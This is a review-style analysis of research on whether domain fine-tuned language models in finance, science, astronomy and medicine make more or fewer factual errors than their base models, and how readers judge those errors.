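κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

People who call most claims true will often agree by chance, here about 60% of the time. Correcting for this gives a kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.57 in the life sciences and 0.06 in the arts and humanities.

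VeriScore agreed with the human judgements 69% of the time, for a kappa of 0.27. The people had mainly used the same web search results as VeriScore, which probably raised the agreement. The comparison with survey papers, which shows the clearest loss of accuracy, agreed with the human judgements 61% of the time, for a kappa of 0.05, barely better than chance. People checked claims only from the two commercial systems, so their judgements don't show whether the scientific models made more false claims than their base models.

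Abu Ahmad and colleagues also point out that their comparison can't separate the effect of scientific text from other differences in training. SciLitLLM's training, for instance, included three million general instructions as well as textbooks and journal articles. Still, none of these seven models trained for scientific work was clearly more accurate than its base model when writing about science.

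### Invented amounts in financial summaries

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, found a much larger effect in a narrower test. They used QLoRA to fine-tune Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model with seven billion weights, on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial summaries, lists of key points and lists of risks. This training was very light, with a single pass that updated the adapter about 63 times. They then trained a second specialist on the same material plus 500 finance questions and 2,000 calculation exercises.

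Each model summarised 240 texts, of which 160 were synthetic and 80 were excerpts from the annual reports that American companies file with their regulator. Half of the texts contained absolute amounts, such as sums of money, and half did not. Li and Liu sorted fabrications into three levels according to what a program needs in order to detect them:

- Overt fabrications are amounts with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion". A program can find these by searching for currency symbols and numbers, then looking for the amount in the source.
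- Covert-explicit fabrications are amounts without a currency, such as "3.3 billion". A program has to pick out the number and compare it with those in the source.
- Covert-implicit fabrications suggest a quantity without stating one, as in "maintained stable debt levels". To find these, a program has to interpret what the sentence means.

The table gives the share of summaries that the researchers' program flagged at each level:

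| Training | Examples | Overt | Covert-explicit | Covert-implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 5.4% | 3.3% | 17.9% |
| Financial writing | 1,000 | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| More financial writing | 3,500 | 64.6% | 16.2% | 9.6% |
| Writing, questions and calculations | 3,500 | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |

The paper is inconsistent about two of these figures. Its abstract gives 98% for the second specialist's overt fabrications, but its tables give 90.8%. It also reports the base model's rate as 5.4%, but 15 summaries in 240 is 6.3%. Neither discrepancy affects the main result.

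The base model's true rate was probably even lower. Fourteen of its 15 flagged summaries were of real reports that contained amounts, and when Li and Liu checked such cases, they found that the model had copied the amounts correctly. The 120 texts without amounts allow a cleaner comparison, because any amount in their summaries can't have come from the text. For these texts, the program flagged one of the base model's summaries, 116 of the first specialist's and 108 of the second's.

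One excerpt, from a report by the chipmaker Nvidia, included a 142% rise in data centre revenue but no amounts. The base model repeated the 142%. The first specialist model gave company revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13%, operating cash flow of USD 1,038 million and a decline in operating income. The second gave the same revenue, growth of 11% and operating cash flow of USD 1,011 million.

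The specialists repeated some of these figures in summaries of unrelated companies. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the first specialist's summaries and "USD 1011 million" in half of the second's, but neither appeared in any of the base model's. "Operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the first specialist's summaries, although the amount that followed was sometimes correct. Li and Liu call this template injection. The models had apparently learned that a financial summary contains revenue, growth and cash flow, and they inserted a stock figure when the source didn't supply one. This fits the idea that models learn a profession's style before its facts, though here the relevant facts were in the source text.

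### More data and better arithmetic

Li and Liu attribute the second specialist's higher rate of fabrication to the questions and calculations in its training data, not to the quantity of data. The second specialist had 3.5 times as many training examples as the first, so they tested the effect of quantity by training another model on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. Its overt rate was 64.6%, lower than either specialist's.

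This control has a serious flaw. On synthetic texts, the model trained on more financial writing tended to repeat one sentence until it ran out of space, and did so in all 27 synthetic cases the researchers examined. A summary that repeats a correct sentence has little room for an invented amount. The 64.6% is therefore probably too low, and the 26-point gap between this model and the second specialist too large. Li and Liu acknowledge the first problem but say the gap is unaffected, which can't be right if one of the two numbers behind it is too low.

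The extra questions and calculations also didn't increase fabrication on every kind of text. On texts without amounts, the second specialist had a slightly lower overt rate than the first (90% against 97%). Its overall rate was higher because of the texts with amounts, where its overt rate was 92%, against 69% for the first. The first specialist seems to have made more use of the amounts in the text than the second did.

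Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the fabrications. Li and Liu trained a separate model only on calculation exercises and tested it on 50 financial calculations. It came within 1% of the right answer on 32% of them, while the base model did so on none. They argue that a model of this kind can learn financial arithmetic, so inability is not the main cause. But 32% is weak evidence of ability, and they did not report how often this model fabricated amounts in summaries. The base model's results support their conclusion better. It got every calculation wrong but still invented almost no amounts, because a faithful summary mostly requires copying.

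Fine-tuning improved performance on other tasks. On an automatic quality score from 1 to 5, with ten samples per task, the first specialist scored 4.9 at extracting key points, compared with 3.8 for its base model, and 4.4 at extracting risks, compared with 3.6. Its score for summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6, but a developer who tested only extraction would have concluded that the training had worked.

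### Which invented amounts are easy to catch

The largest increase was in overt fabrications, which are the easiest kind for a program to find. To check their program, Li and Liu had two people label the models' summaries of 50 texts. The two agreed that a summary contained an overt fabrication in 88 cases, and the program had flagged 87 of them, a detectability of 99%. It found only 39 of 73 covert-explicit fabrications (53%) and 19 of 35 covert-implicit ones (54%).

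The second figure may be too low, since the people and the program seem to have counted differently. When a summary contained "USD 3.3 billion", the bare "3.3 billion" could be counted as a separate covert fabrication or not. In texts that contained amounts, the program often flagged the same expression at both levels. The covert-explicit rates therefore partly count the overt fabrications again, and they don't show that the specialist models also made many subtler errors.

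At the covert-implicit level, the base model had the highest rate, 17.9%. Li and Liu attribute this to a fault in the program, which flagged phrases such as "remained stable" that the model had taken from the source. But they also say the program was supposed to ignore any such word that appeared in the source. Whatever the cause, the results at this level can't show whether fine-tuning made implied claims more or less accurate.

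The study also can't show whether the specialists' errors were harder to catch than the base model's, because the base model made almost no overt errors. It does show that one specialist can produce many errors that a simple program would find, since a filter that compared every currency amount with the source would catch nearly all the overt ones.

A reader with only the summary would find the error much harder to spot, because the invented growth of 13% looks ordinary for a large company and the true figure of 142% looks like a mistake. Only someone who read summaries of many companies could notice that several had the same revenue. Li and Liu didn't test readers, so we don't know how many people would be fooled.

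The result also comes from one small model and one set of synthetic examples, and the researchers note that different training text would produce different stock figures. They suggest, but haven't tried, adding examples in which the correct summary contains no amounts, to teach the model to leave them out. If that worked, the problem would lie more in the choice of examples than in financial training itself.

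### Familiar questions and unfamiliar names

A specialist model can do well on a test that resembles its training data while having learned little about the subject. Porwal and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model to answer questions about the Lamini software library. It answered 18% of questions wrongly when they were very similar to its training questions. The error rate rose only to 24% on 38 harder questions, which GPT-4 made by merging pairs of test questions. One wrong answer was that the library could process audio and video "to generate high-quality content"; the reference answer was that video would probably need additional software.

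These error rates may be too low. GPT-4 graded the answers by comparing them with a reference answer. Answers that agreed with the reference and added relevant detail counted as correct, and these made up 38% of the answers to the familiar questions. The grading instructions did not require GPT-4 to check the added details against the documentation, so an answer could include invented details and still count as correct.

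The model did far worse on the library's individual functions. It passed all the tests described in the previous section for only one of the 39, filter_fn, which filters data. Porwal and colleagues asked whether filter_fn and a similar command in another program were both used for filtering, and the model correctly said yes. They then asked whether the two had any similarities, and it said no.

A customer who asked the fine-tuned model the usual questions would get correct answers about four times in five, and might reasonably trust it with an unusual one. Its wrong answers were written in the same fluent style as its right ones. But the researchers didn't run the same tests on the untuned Llama 2, which had probably never been trained on the library. It might have got nearly everything wrong, in which case fine-tuning would have removed many errors, even if it taught the model little about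 individual functions.

### Cases where fine-tuning reduced errors

Some specialist models clearly outperform their base models. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of research on fact-checking and language models, reports that models adapted to fields such as medicine or science often outperform general ones in those fields. Some of its examples are small models trained to pick out claims or judge whether they are true. These tasks differ from writing, because a model that only labels claims as true or false can't invent a reference or an amount. Porwal and colleagues cite a chip-design model that was about 20% more accurate at its work than the Llama 2 models it was based on.

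Astronomy has some of the best direct comparisons. Researchers there often test models with multiple-choice questions, such as the 4,425 that *AstroMLab 1* (2024) drew from a journal of review articles. *AstroMLab 3* (2024) reports that AstroSage, a specialist model with eight billion weights, answered 80.9% of such questions correctly, compared with 72.9% for its base, Llama 3.1 8B. AstroSage therefore made about 30% fewer errors than its base. It also matched GPT-4o, a general model that was far more expensive at the time.

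If these were statements and a reader checking them caught half of the base model's errors, the reader would miss more errors from AstroSage than from the base model only if they caught fewer than 29% of AstroSage's.

An earlier family of astronomy models had mixed results. *AstroMLab 2* (2024) reports that two specialists built on Llama 2 7B scored about 44%, down from 51.3% for the base model. Two built on Llama 3 8B scored about 72%, almost the same as their base. One built on Llama 2 70B scored 75.4%, up from 71.4%. The developers blamed some of the difficulty on a shortage of astronomy questions and answers for fine-tuning, which suggests that raw text from a field isn't always enough.

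The gains may extend beyond multiple choice. *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (2026) reports gains over baseline of 0.083 for the smaller AstroSage model and 0.074 for a larger one with 70 billion weights, but a loss of 0.037 for a specialist from the earlier family. Whether fine-tuning helps seems to depend heavily on how developers do it, even within one field and at one model size.

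AstroSage and OpenScholar are both based on Llama 3.1 8B, but AstroSage looks like a success and OpenScholar like a slight failure, partly because researchers tested them differently. AstroSage answered multiple-choice questions, so it only had to recognise the correct answer. SciFactCheck required OpenScholar to write a whole paragraph with a list of references. AstroSage's score of 80.9% therefore shows that it learned a good deal of astronomy, but not how often it would make up a reference when asked for one.

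## Medicine: specialist models compared with general ones

Researchers have compared many medical models with general ones, but often the general model isn't the one the specialist was built from. A specialist and its own base model differ only in the further training, so a difference in their scores shows what that training did. If the specialist is smaller or older than the general model, then size or what developers learned in the years between could also explain the difference. Such comparisons may help a hospital choose a product, but they can't show whether medical training made a model better or worse.

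### A large gap in favour of general models

In 2025, the *medical hallucination* project compared seven general models with four medical ones. The median general model gave answers free of hallucinations 76.6% of the time, while the median medical model did so 51.3% of the time. The reported test statistic implies that the general model did better in 27 of the 28 pairings of a general model with a medical one.

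The seven tasks came from Med-HALT, an existing benchmark. Three test reasoning by asking the model to judge whether a suggested answer to a medical question is right, notice that none of the listed options is correct, or recognize that the question itself is nonsense. The other four test memory of PubMed, a public index of medical papers, for example by asking for the web address of a paper with a given title. The researchers define a medical hallucination as an error that could alter clinical decisions, which a wrong web address would rarely do.

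An early version of the study scored the models as Med-HALT does:

score = share right − 0.25 × share wrong

A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly scores 0.5, and one that guesses among five options scores about zero. That version also used a program to measure how similar each answer was in meaning to the correct answer and to the question. The medical models scored 0.1 to 0.4 on this measure, and the best general models scored 0.7 to 0.9. However, a model could raise its score just by repeating the question.

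Asking a model to reason step by step reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 87.6% of the time without this instruction and more than 97% of the time with it. Physicians who examined the remaining errors attributed 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing, not to missing knowledge. If that is typical, further training on medical text would not fix most of these errors.

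### Size and age

The medical models in the early version of the study were PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca and AlpaCare, all built on Meta's early Llama models. MedAlpaca and AlpaCare have 13 billion weights each. The general models included GPT-4o, o1-preview and Gemini 2.0, which are commercial, newer and almost certainly much larger. The later version included MedGemma, a newer medical model from Google, but the medical models still scored only between 28.6% and 61.9%. The researchers attribute the general models' success to broad knowledge and reasoning from large-scale pretraining, which small medical models lack regardless of how good their medical training was.

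Age can produce a gap this large even between models of about the same size. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) gives the share of answers labelled as hallucinations for three medical models and one general one, mostly on exam questions:

| Model | Base | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | Llama | 57.3% |
| Meditron 7B | Llama 2 | 55.7% |
| BioMistral 7B | Mistral | 44.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (general) | Llama 3.1 | 20.8% |

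The error rates fall with each newer base model, from early 2023 to mid-2024. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, PMC-LLaMA and Meditron were wrong 71% of the time. Random guessing among the four options would be wrong 75% of the time.

Some of these errors may have little to do with medicine. *PeruMedQA* (2025) tested medical models on Peruvian exam questions and told them to answer with a single letter from A to E. Meditron 7B failed to give a valid letter 66.37% of the time, compared with 0.02% for the largest MedGemma model. *PeruMedQA* calls these failures hallucinations, but an answer such as "K" contains no false medical claim, and a reader would notice the error at once.

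*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) nevertheless treats the gap between 76.6% and 51.3% as an effect of specialist training. It argues that fine-tuning on narrow clinical text gives a model strong expectations, which lead it to invent details in ambiguous cases, while broader training leaves a model more aware of its uncertainty. This explanation is plausible, and resembles the shortcut that Ghosal and colleagues found in models trained on poorly stored facts. But none of the figures the paper cites compares a specialist model with the base model it was fine-tuned from. The paper also gives a p-value below 0.001 for the gap, where the original study reports 0.012. With seven models against four, the original study's test can't produce a value below about 0.006, however large the gap.

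The review *Promises and challenges of applying large language models in the healthcare domain* comes to the opposite view, that specialist models such as Google's Med-PaLM 2 have "superior knowledge fidelity". It also covers models of very different ages and sizes.

In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, the largest MedGemma often came second, but the other medical models did no better than several general ones. The researchers caution that the models also differed in generation, scale and overall capability, so the results are not evidence that medical fine-tuning is ineffective.

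Size still matters when choosing a tool. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told JMIR, a publisher of medical research, that general models often outperform "smaller bespoke models" once they are large enough to take in specialist material. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) report that general models outperformed commercial clinical tools, some of which cite sources. A later section covers these tools.

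### Each medical model against its own base

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) does bear on the effect of training, because it compared each medical model with the model its developers had started from. It tested seven language models, including Meditron, BioMistral and OpenBioLLM, and their base models on 13 sets of medical questions with fixed answers. It also tested two models that read images as well as text, and their bases, on eight further sets.

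Jeong and colleagues first chose a prompt for each model separately. A model's score can change a good deal with the layout of the question and the worked examples before it, and the prompt that suits one model rarely suits another. Tuning a prompt for a new medical model and then reusing it for the general model it was built from therefore tends to make the medical model look better. The researchers tried up to 110 combinations of layout and examples for each model, picked the one that worked best on practice questions, and used it for the real test.

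To decide which differences were too small to count, they drew 10,000 random samples of the test questions for each pair of models and each test. Each sample was as large as the original set but could include the same question more than once. They calculated the difference in accuracy on each sample. A medical model won only if the middle 95% of these differences were all above zero, and lost only if they were all below it.

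With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. BioMistral was the only language model that improved consistently, and both it and its base model performed fairly poorly. Its medical training seems to have helped, but its hallucination rate is more than twice that of Llama 3.1.

Jeong and colleagues suggest that the base models' original training already covered much of the medical material. Most developers of general models don't disclose their training data, but it may well include the same journal articles that developers of medical models use later. In that case, the further training would have added few new facts.

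*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the study, added three more medical models and eight sets of questions about real clinical notes. Some of these questions asked what an abbreviation in a note stood for, the kind of problem Shah described with "ASA". On the clinical-note questions, the medical models won 26.7% of the comparisons, tied 16.7% and lost 56.7%. Many of these models were trained on journal articles, which differ greatly from hurried notes full of jargon and bad grammar.

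The researchers also fine-tuned both models in each pair on practice questions for each test to see whether medical training gave a better starting point. After this fine-tuning, the medical models scored only 1.6 percentage points higher on average on exam-style questions and had no significant advantage on clinical notes.

Most earlier claims of improvement rested on weaker comparisons. Of the nine model releases that Jeong and colleagues reviewed, three included no comparison with the base model, and none included a test of statistical significance. Their own comparison is also limited, because "medical" training sometimes included a good deal of general material, such as ordinary chatbot conversations for Clinical-Camel, and OpenBioLLM's developers didn't disclose their data. The losses might come from how particular teams trained their models rather than from medical text itself.

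### Newer medical models

All of those models date from 2024 or earlier. MedGemma, which Google released in 2025, is a better test of current practice, because the same company made both the specialist and its base, Gemma 3. According to Google's model card, as reposted by AlphaNeural, the version of MedGemma with four billion weights made fewer errors than its base on every text test. These are the shares of wrong answers:

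| Test | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 49.3% | 35.6% | 28% |
| MedMCQA | 54.6% | 44.3% | 19% |
| PubMedQA | 31.6% | 26.6% | 16% |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 32.8% | 30.0% | 9% |
| AfriMed-QA | 52.0% | 48.0% | 8% |
| MedXpertQA | 88.4% | 85.8% | 3% |

The difference on AfriMed-QA is one question out of 25. The largest gains are on MedQA and MedMCQA, which both have large public sets of practice questions. Jeong and colleagues left the Med42 models out of their exam comparisons because those models had trained on such sets. Medical training made little difference on MedXpertQA, where both models were wrong more than 85% of the time.

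MedGemma also improved on a task closer to a consultation. In AgentClinic, a model questions a simulated patient, here played by GPT-4o, before making a diagnosis. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) gives the model with 27 billion weights a score of 56.2 on one measure, compared with 50.7 for its base model, and 46.0 on another, compared with 35.2. This gain is more convincing than one on exam questions because the model had to decide what to ask.

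These are the developer's own results, and none of the studies discussed here repeated them with Jeong and colleagues' precautions. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares the next version with Gemma 3, Google's much larger Gemini 3 and a small general model from Alibaba. The developer set MedGemma's temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero after informal tests on practice data, but left the other models at their default settings. It also updated the prompts for MedGemma 1.5. Such choices could account for small differences in MedGemma's favour, but probably not for a drop in MedQA errors of more than a quarter like the first version's.

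MedGemma thus appears to make fewer errors than Gemma 3, but the version of MedGemma that *Medical Hallucination* tested did far worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A clinic that can only run a small model on its own computers, perhaps to keep patient records private, would have reason to choose MedGemma over Gemma 3. If it could also use a large general model, the medical label would be a poor reason to choose MedGemma.

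### Exam scores and written answers

We can learn little from an exam score about how a model's wrong answers read. In one set-up, Jeong and colleagues limited each model to the letter of an option and took the most probable letter, so a wrong "C" from a medical model looks the same as a wrong "C" from its base model. If the wrong option is tempting, that is because the examiner wrote it to tempt students, not because of anything the model wrote.

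As with AstroSage, multiple-choice results don't show how often a model would invent something in a written answer, leave out an operation the patient had, or add a hedge that would prompt a reader to check. A model could therefore improve on exams while its written errors became more frequent, more believable or both.

*MedVH*, a benchmark for models that read medical images, found that medical models did better than general ones on standard medical tasks but hallucinated more on tasks designed to provoke hallucination. Differences in size and age between the two groups of models may have contributed here too.

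A model's results can vary widely even between tests that use written answers. AlpaCare did badly on Med-HALT, but in *Truth, Trust, and Trouble* its answers to more than 1,000 health questions were 91.7% accurate, the best result among three small models, though it was also the largest of them. Ordinary health questions are presumably easier than questions designed to be unanswerable, and they may be closer to what patients ask.

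*Med-HEAL* (2026) found that 348 of BioMistral's 962 written answers to questions about patients' hospital notes (36.2%) were wrong. When the researchers asked the model to criticise its own answers, it often produced unrelated biomedical facts instead, which they think it had picked up in fine-tuning. A doctor would probably notice that such a reply had nothing to do with the patient, but a patient might not, because every sentence could sound medical. *Med-HEAL* didn't run the same test on BioMistral's base model, so the medical training may not be the cause.

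Consistency is not a reliable sign that an answer is right, either. *Do No Harm?* (2026) compared open medical models with customised medical chatbots on the web. The chatbots were more accurate on average, but the open models' answers to a repeated question varied less in meaning. Someone who checked an open model by asking twice could easily get the same mistake again and take it as confirmation.

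The *medical hallucination* project page states that medical errors can be harder to detect because the language "often appears clinically valid". The researchers asked seven people with medical degrees or equivalent expertise to mark written answers about 20 published hospital cases. Those answers came from five general models, and the researchers didn't test the claim by showing readers errors from both a medical model and its base model.

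Error rates in the study depend heavily on who marks the answers. One answer put the events of a patient's illness in order. The first annotator objected that it left out a gastric bypass from six years earlier, which was crucial to the diagnosis. The second objected to its treatment of the patient's visits to the doctor, and the third said it placed some findings at the wrong time. All the annotators could consult medical references. To measure agreement, the researchers divided the number of labels two annotators shared by the number either had used. The average was 0.27 for the type of hallucination and 0.35 for the level of risk, where 1 is complete agreement. A single doctor reviewing such an answer would probably miss something that a colleague would catch.

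### What professionals report

The same researchers surveyed 75 people between September and December 2024, of whom 70 gave complete responses. Only 23 of the 75 were physicians, although the researchers describe it as a survey of clinicians. Another 29 were medical researchers, and 15 were data scientists or analysts. According to the published summary, 91.8% had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought these could harm patients. In an earlier version of the paper, only 37 people had encountered them, so the 91.8% figure is uncertain.

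Respondents encountered hallucinations most often in literature reviews (38 mentions) and data analysis (25). Diagnosis had 15 mentions and treatment recommendations had 13. Most of those who rated the effect of hallucinations on their work called it low or moderate, while seven called it high or very high.

Fifty-one people (85%) checked the output against an outside source when they came across a hallucination. Twelve asked a colleague or another expert, 11 ignored the faulty output, and 11 stopped using the tool. Checking an outside source may not reveal an omission, such as the missing gastric bypass, unless the reader goes back to the full record.

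A survey like this can count only the errors that people noticed. Someone who accepts every false statement would report no errors, so a tool with very convincing errors could look better than one with clumsy errors. Respondents mentioned ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini most often, which are all general tools, so most of the errors they had in mind probably didn't come from specialist models.

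## How people judge the output of fine-tuned models

An experiment can count the errors people miss, which a survey cannot, if the researchers know beforehand which answers are wrong. Three well-known experiments on fine-tuned models do this at least partly. In one, clinicians and laypeople rated a medical model and its base model; in another, crowd workers rated models trained to imitate ChatGPT; in the third, people working under time limits judged answers from models before and after training on human approval. The experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and used models far weaker than today's, so they are better evidence of how training can affect readers than of how often current products mislead them.

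### Med-PaLM and its base model

Med-PaLM is a medical version of Flan-PaLM, a general Google model with 540 billion weights, already trained to follow instructions. *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support* describes the study that introduced Med-PaLM as one of the earliest influential evaluations of a medical language model. In that study, *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) put 140 health questions to both models and a panel of clinicians. Most were questions people commonly type into a search engine. Nine other clinicians rated the answers without knowing where each came from, and five laypeople in India rated their helpfulness. Only one clinician and one layperson rated each answer.

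The medical training was light. It left Flan-PaLM's weights unchanged and only added 100 learned lists of numbers before every question, where the words of an instruction would normally go. The lists contain 1.84 million numbers, about three for every million weights in the model. The training data consisted of 40 questions with answers written by clinicians. This method adapts a model to a field by training on examples, though it isn't fine-tuning in the strict sense because the weights don't change. The comparison is unusually clean because the two models are otherwise identical.

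The table shows the share of answers that received each rating:

| Rating | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Leaves out important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Contains inappropriate or incorrect content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Helpful (rated by laypeople) | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |
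| Addresses the question (rated by laypeople) | 90.8% | 94.4% | 95.9% |

On most ratings, Med-PaLM closed most or all of the gap between Flan-PaLM and the clinicians. The exception was incorrect content, which didn't fall as the other ratings improved. Med-PaLM's answers were about 13 times as likely as the clinicians' to contain it.

The apparent rise from 16.1% to 18.7% is only about four answers and could easily be chance. In the preprint of the same study, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022) give each figure a margin of about three points, which appears to be a single standard error, so the 2.6-point difference is well within the uncertainty. Two related ratings in the preprint moved the other way. Answers showing incorrect recall of medical knowledge fell from 23.1% to 16.9%, and answers showing incorrect reasoning fell from 14.3% to 10.1%, but these changes could be chance too. The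 study can't show whether errors became more or less common, but it does show a large rise in agreement with consensus, about six times its standard error.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that Med-PaLM learned to write more detailed answers, which leave out less but have more room for mistakes. The ratings count answers that contain at least one error, so they depend on length. If each claim in an answer has the same chance e of being wrong, independently of the others, then an answer with n claims contains an error with probability

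1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

In an invented example, a model that makes five claims per answer and gets 3% of them wrong will have an error in 14% of its answers. A model that makes ten claims per answer and gets 2% wrong will have an error in 18%. The second model is more reliable claim by claim, but its readers see a flawed answer more often.

### Errors inside good answers

Most of Med-PaLM's flawed answers were broadly right. Clinicians found that 92.6% of its answers agreed with consensus, but 18.7% contained something inappropriate or incorrect. Since only 7.4% disagreed with consensus, at least 11.3% of all answers agreed with it and still contained a flaw. The same arithmetic gives no minimum for Flan-PaLM, because the answers that disagreed with consensus could include all of the flawed ones.

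An error in a broadly right answer is probably harder for a layperson to spot, because someone who checks the main point and finds it correct may not check the rest. One published example shows how this could happen. A physician and Med-PaLM both answered the question of whether stress causes nosebleeds. The physician wrote two sentences that gave raised blood pressure as the link. Med-PaLM's answer was several times as long. It also mentioned blood pressure, but added in two consecutive sentences that stress affects blood clotting. The researchers present the physician's answer as incomplete. A layperson would struggle to tell whether the claim about clotting is as well established as the one about blood pressure.

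The training probably didn't add much medical knowledge to the model, because 40 examples can't contain much. In a preliminary test, the researchers used the same method to train a version of Flan-PaLM for medical exams, and it scored 67.2% on MedQA, compared with 67.6% for Flan-PaLM itself. More likely, the training led the model to include more of what it had already learned, in the form a careful clinician would use. That helps readers, and it probably explains why omissions fell by two thirds.

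Two choices in Med-PaLM's training may have favoured answers that look good. The clinicians who wrote the training examples discarded questions they couldn't answer ideally, for instance because the necessary information wasn't known. The model therefore had few if any examples of how to respond when a question has no good answer. The researchers also trained several versions and kept the one whose answers a clinician ranked highest.

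### What the laypeople's ratings can show

Laypeople rated 80.3% of Med-PaLM's answers helpful, up from 60.6% for Flan-PaLM, while the share with incorrect content did not measurably fall. This does not show that medical training made the errors more convincing, because the answers had also improved in ways that should make them more helpful, and the laypeople were asked whether the answers were helpful and relevant, not whether they believed them.

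The averages don't show that laypeople liked the flawed answers. Laypeople considered 19.7% of Med-PaLM's answers unhelpful, and clinicians found incorrect content in 18.7%. These could be nearly the same answers, which would make the laypeople excellent judges. That is unlikely, but only comparing the two ratings answer by answer could rule it out.

The clinicians' ratings aren't entirely consistent either. According to the preprint, 10.7% of Med-PaLM's answers contained inappropriate or incorrect content of great clinical significance, yet clinicians thought that only 5.9% could lead to harm. So for at least one answer in 21, the rater found a serious flaw but expected no harm from it. Singhal and colleagues describe the harm ratings as subjective estimates. Only one clinician rated each answer, so no second rater could catch an error that the first missed.

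### What Med-PaLM 2 changed

In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) built Med-PaLM 2 by fine-tuning PaLM 2, a newer base model than Med-PaLM's, on about 193,000 medical questions. All but 64 were multiple-choice exam questions, although the researchers gave the 64 longer examples extra weight. They didn't ask anyone to rate answers from PaLM 2 without the medical training, so an improvement over Med-PaLM could come from the new base model, the larger training set or both.

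The study returned to the same 140 questions, with three raters for each new answer and the existing ratings for Med-PaLM:

| Rating | Med-PaLM | Med-PaLM 2 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with consensus | 92.9% | 91.7% | 92.1% |
| Could lead to harm | 5.7% | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| Contains inaccurate or irrelevant information | 18.6% | 10.0% | 2.9% |
| Shows incorrect recall of knowledge | 17.1% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
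| Extremely helpful (rated by laypeople) | 17.1% | 64.3% | not reported |

This time the specific errors became less common, but the overall verdicts stayed the same. The drop in incorrect recall was statistically significant, while the drop in inaccurate or irrelevant information just missed statistical significance (p = 0.066). On 240 harder questions, chosen to provoke harmful or biased answers, the share of answers with inaccurate or irrelevant information fell from 34.9% to 15.3%, a drop far too large to be chance.

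Together, the two studies show that overall verdicts are a poor guide to specific errors. Agreement with consensus rose by 31 points from Flan-PaLM to Med-PaLM, with no clear change in errors. It stayed level from Med-PaLM to Med-PaLM 2, although errors became less common. A developer who tracked only the overall verdict would have credited the improvement in accuracy to Med-PaLM instead of Med-PaLM 2.

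The laypeople gave the top rating for helpfulness 64.3% of the time, up from 17.1%. The fall in errors may explain some of the increase, but the length of the answers is another likely cause. The median Med-PaLM 2 answer had 794 characters, compared with 566 for Med-PaLM and 338 for physicians.

Physicians seem to have liked longer answers too. The researchers showed them pairs of answers to 1,066 questions, one by Med-PaLM 2 and one by a physician, and asked which was better in nine respects. They preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers in eight. They judged that its answer better reflected medical consensus in 72.9% of pairs and that the physician's did in 11.8%, with the rest tied. The exception was again content that shouldn't be there. They found more inaccurate or irrelevant information in Med-PaLM 2's answer in 26.6% of pairs, and in the physician's in 14.1%.

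Physicians credited Med-PaLM 2 with better recall of medical knowledge in 80.1% of the pairs, so in at least 6.7% they must have found that its answer both showed more knowledge and contained more that was wrong or irrelevant. In those pairs they had noticed the flaws and weighed them against the extra detail, which a layperson could not have done without knowing which details were flawed.

Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the length of its answers may have helped Med-PaLM 2. The physicians who wrote the competing answers knew they were writing for laypeople, but had no information about a particular patient and no examples of answers that raters would consider good. They may have kept their answers short because patients often need a short answer.

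### Copying ChatGPT's style

In 2023, many developers were fine-tuning small open models on answers written by ChatGPT, and some claimed to have nearly matched it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how much such models had learned. They fine-tuned three models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on a large collection of conversations and answers that ChatGPT had produced for other people. The material covered all kinds of subjects, so the models imitated ChatGPT generally rather than specializing in one field. The study is still the clearest case of the possibility raised earlier, that a model can learn a style without learning the facts that go with it.

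For 255 new prompts, about 70 crowd workers compared an imitation model's answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

The researchers then gave the models tests with fixed answers, covering exam subjects, factual questions and programming. The imitation models did no better than their base models on any test, and sometimes did worse. More imitation data didn't help, and accuracy on the factual questions declined. A larger base model improved both the test scores and the ratings.

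Gudibande and colleagues conclude that the crowd workers rewarded confident, well-structured answers and missed factual errors that would have taken expertise or time to find. In one example, someone asked how "actor-critic", a reinforcement learning method, improves on an older one called REINFORCE. ChatGPT and the imitation model both opened with an overview, listed several differences and closed with a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct. The researchers judged the imitation model's answer to be wrong throughout, including its claim that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action. Someone new to the subject would have little reason to prefer one answer to the other.

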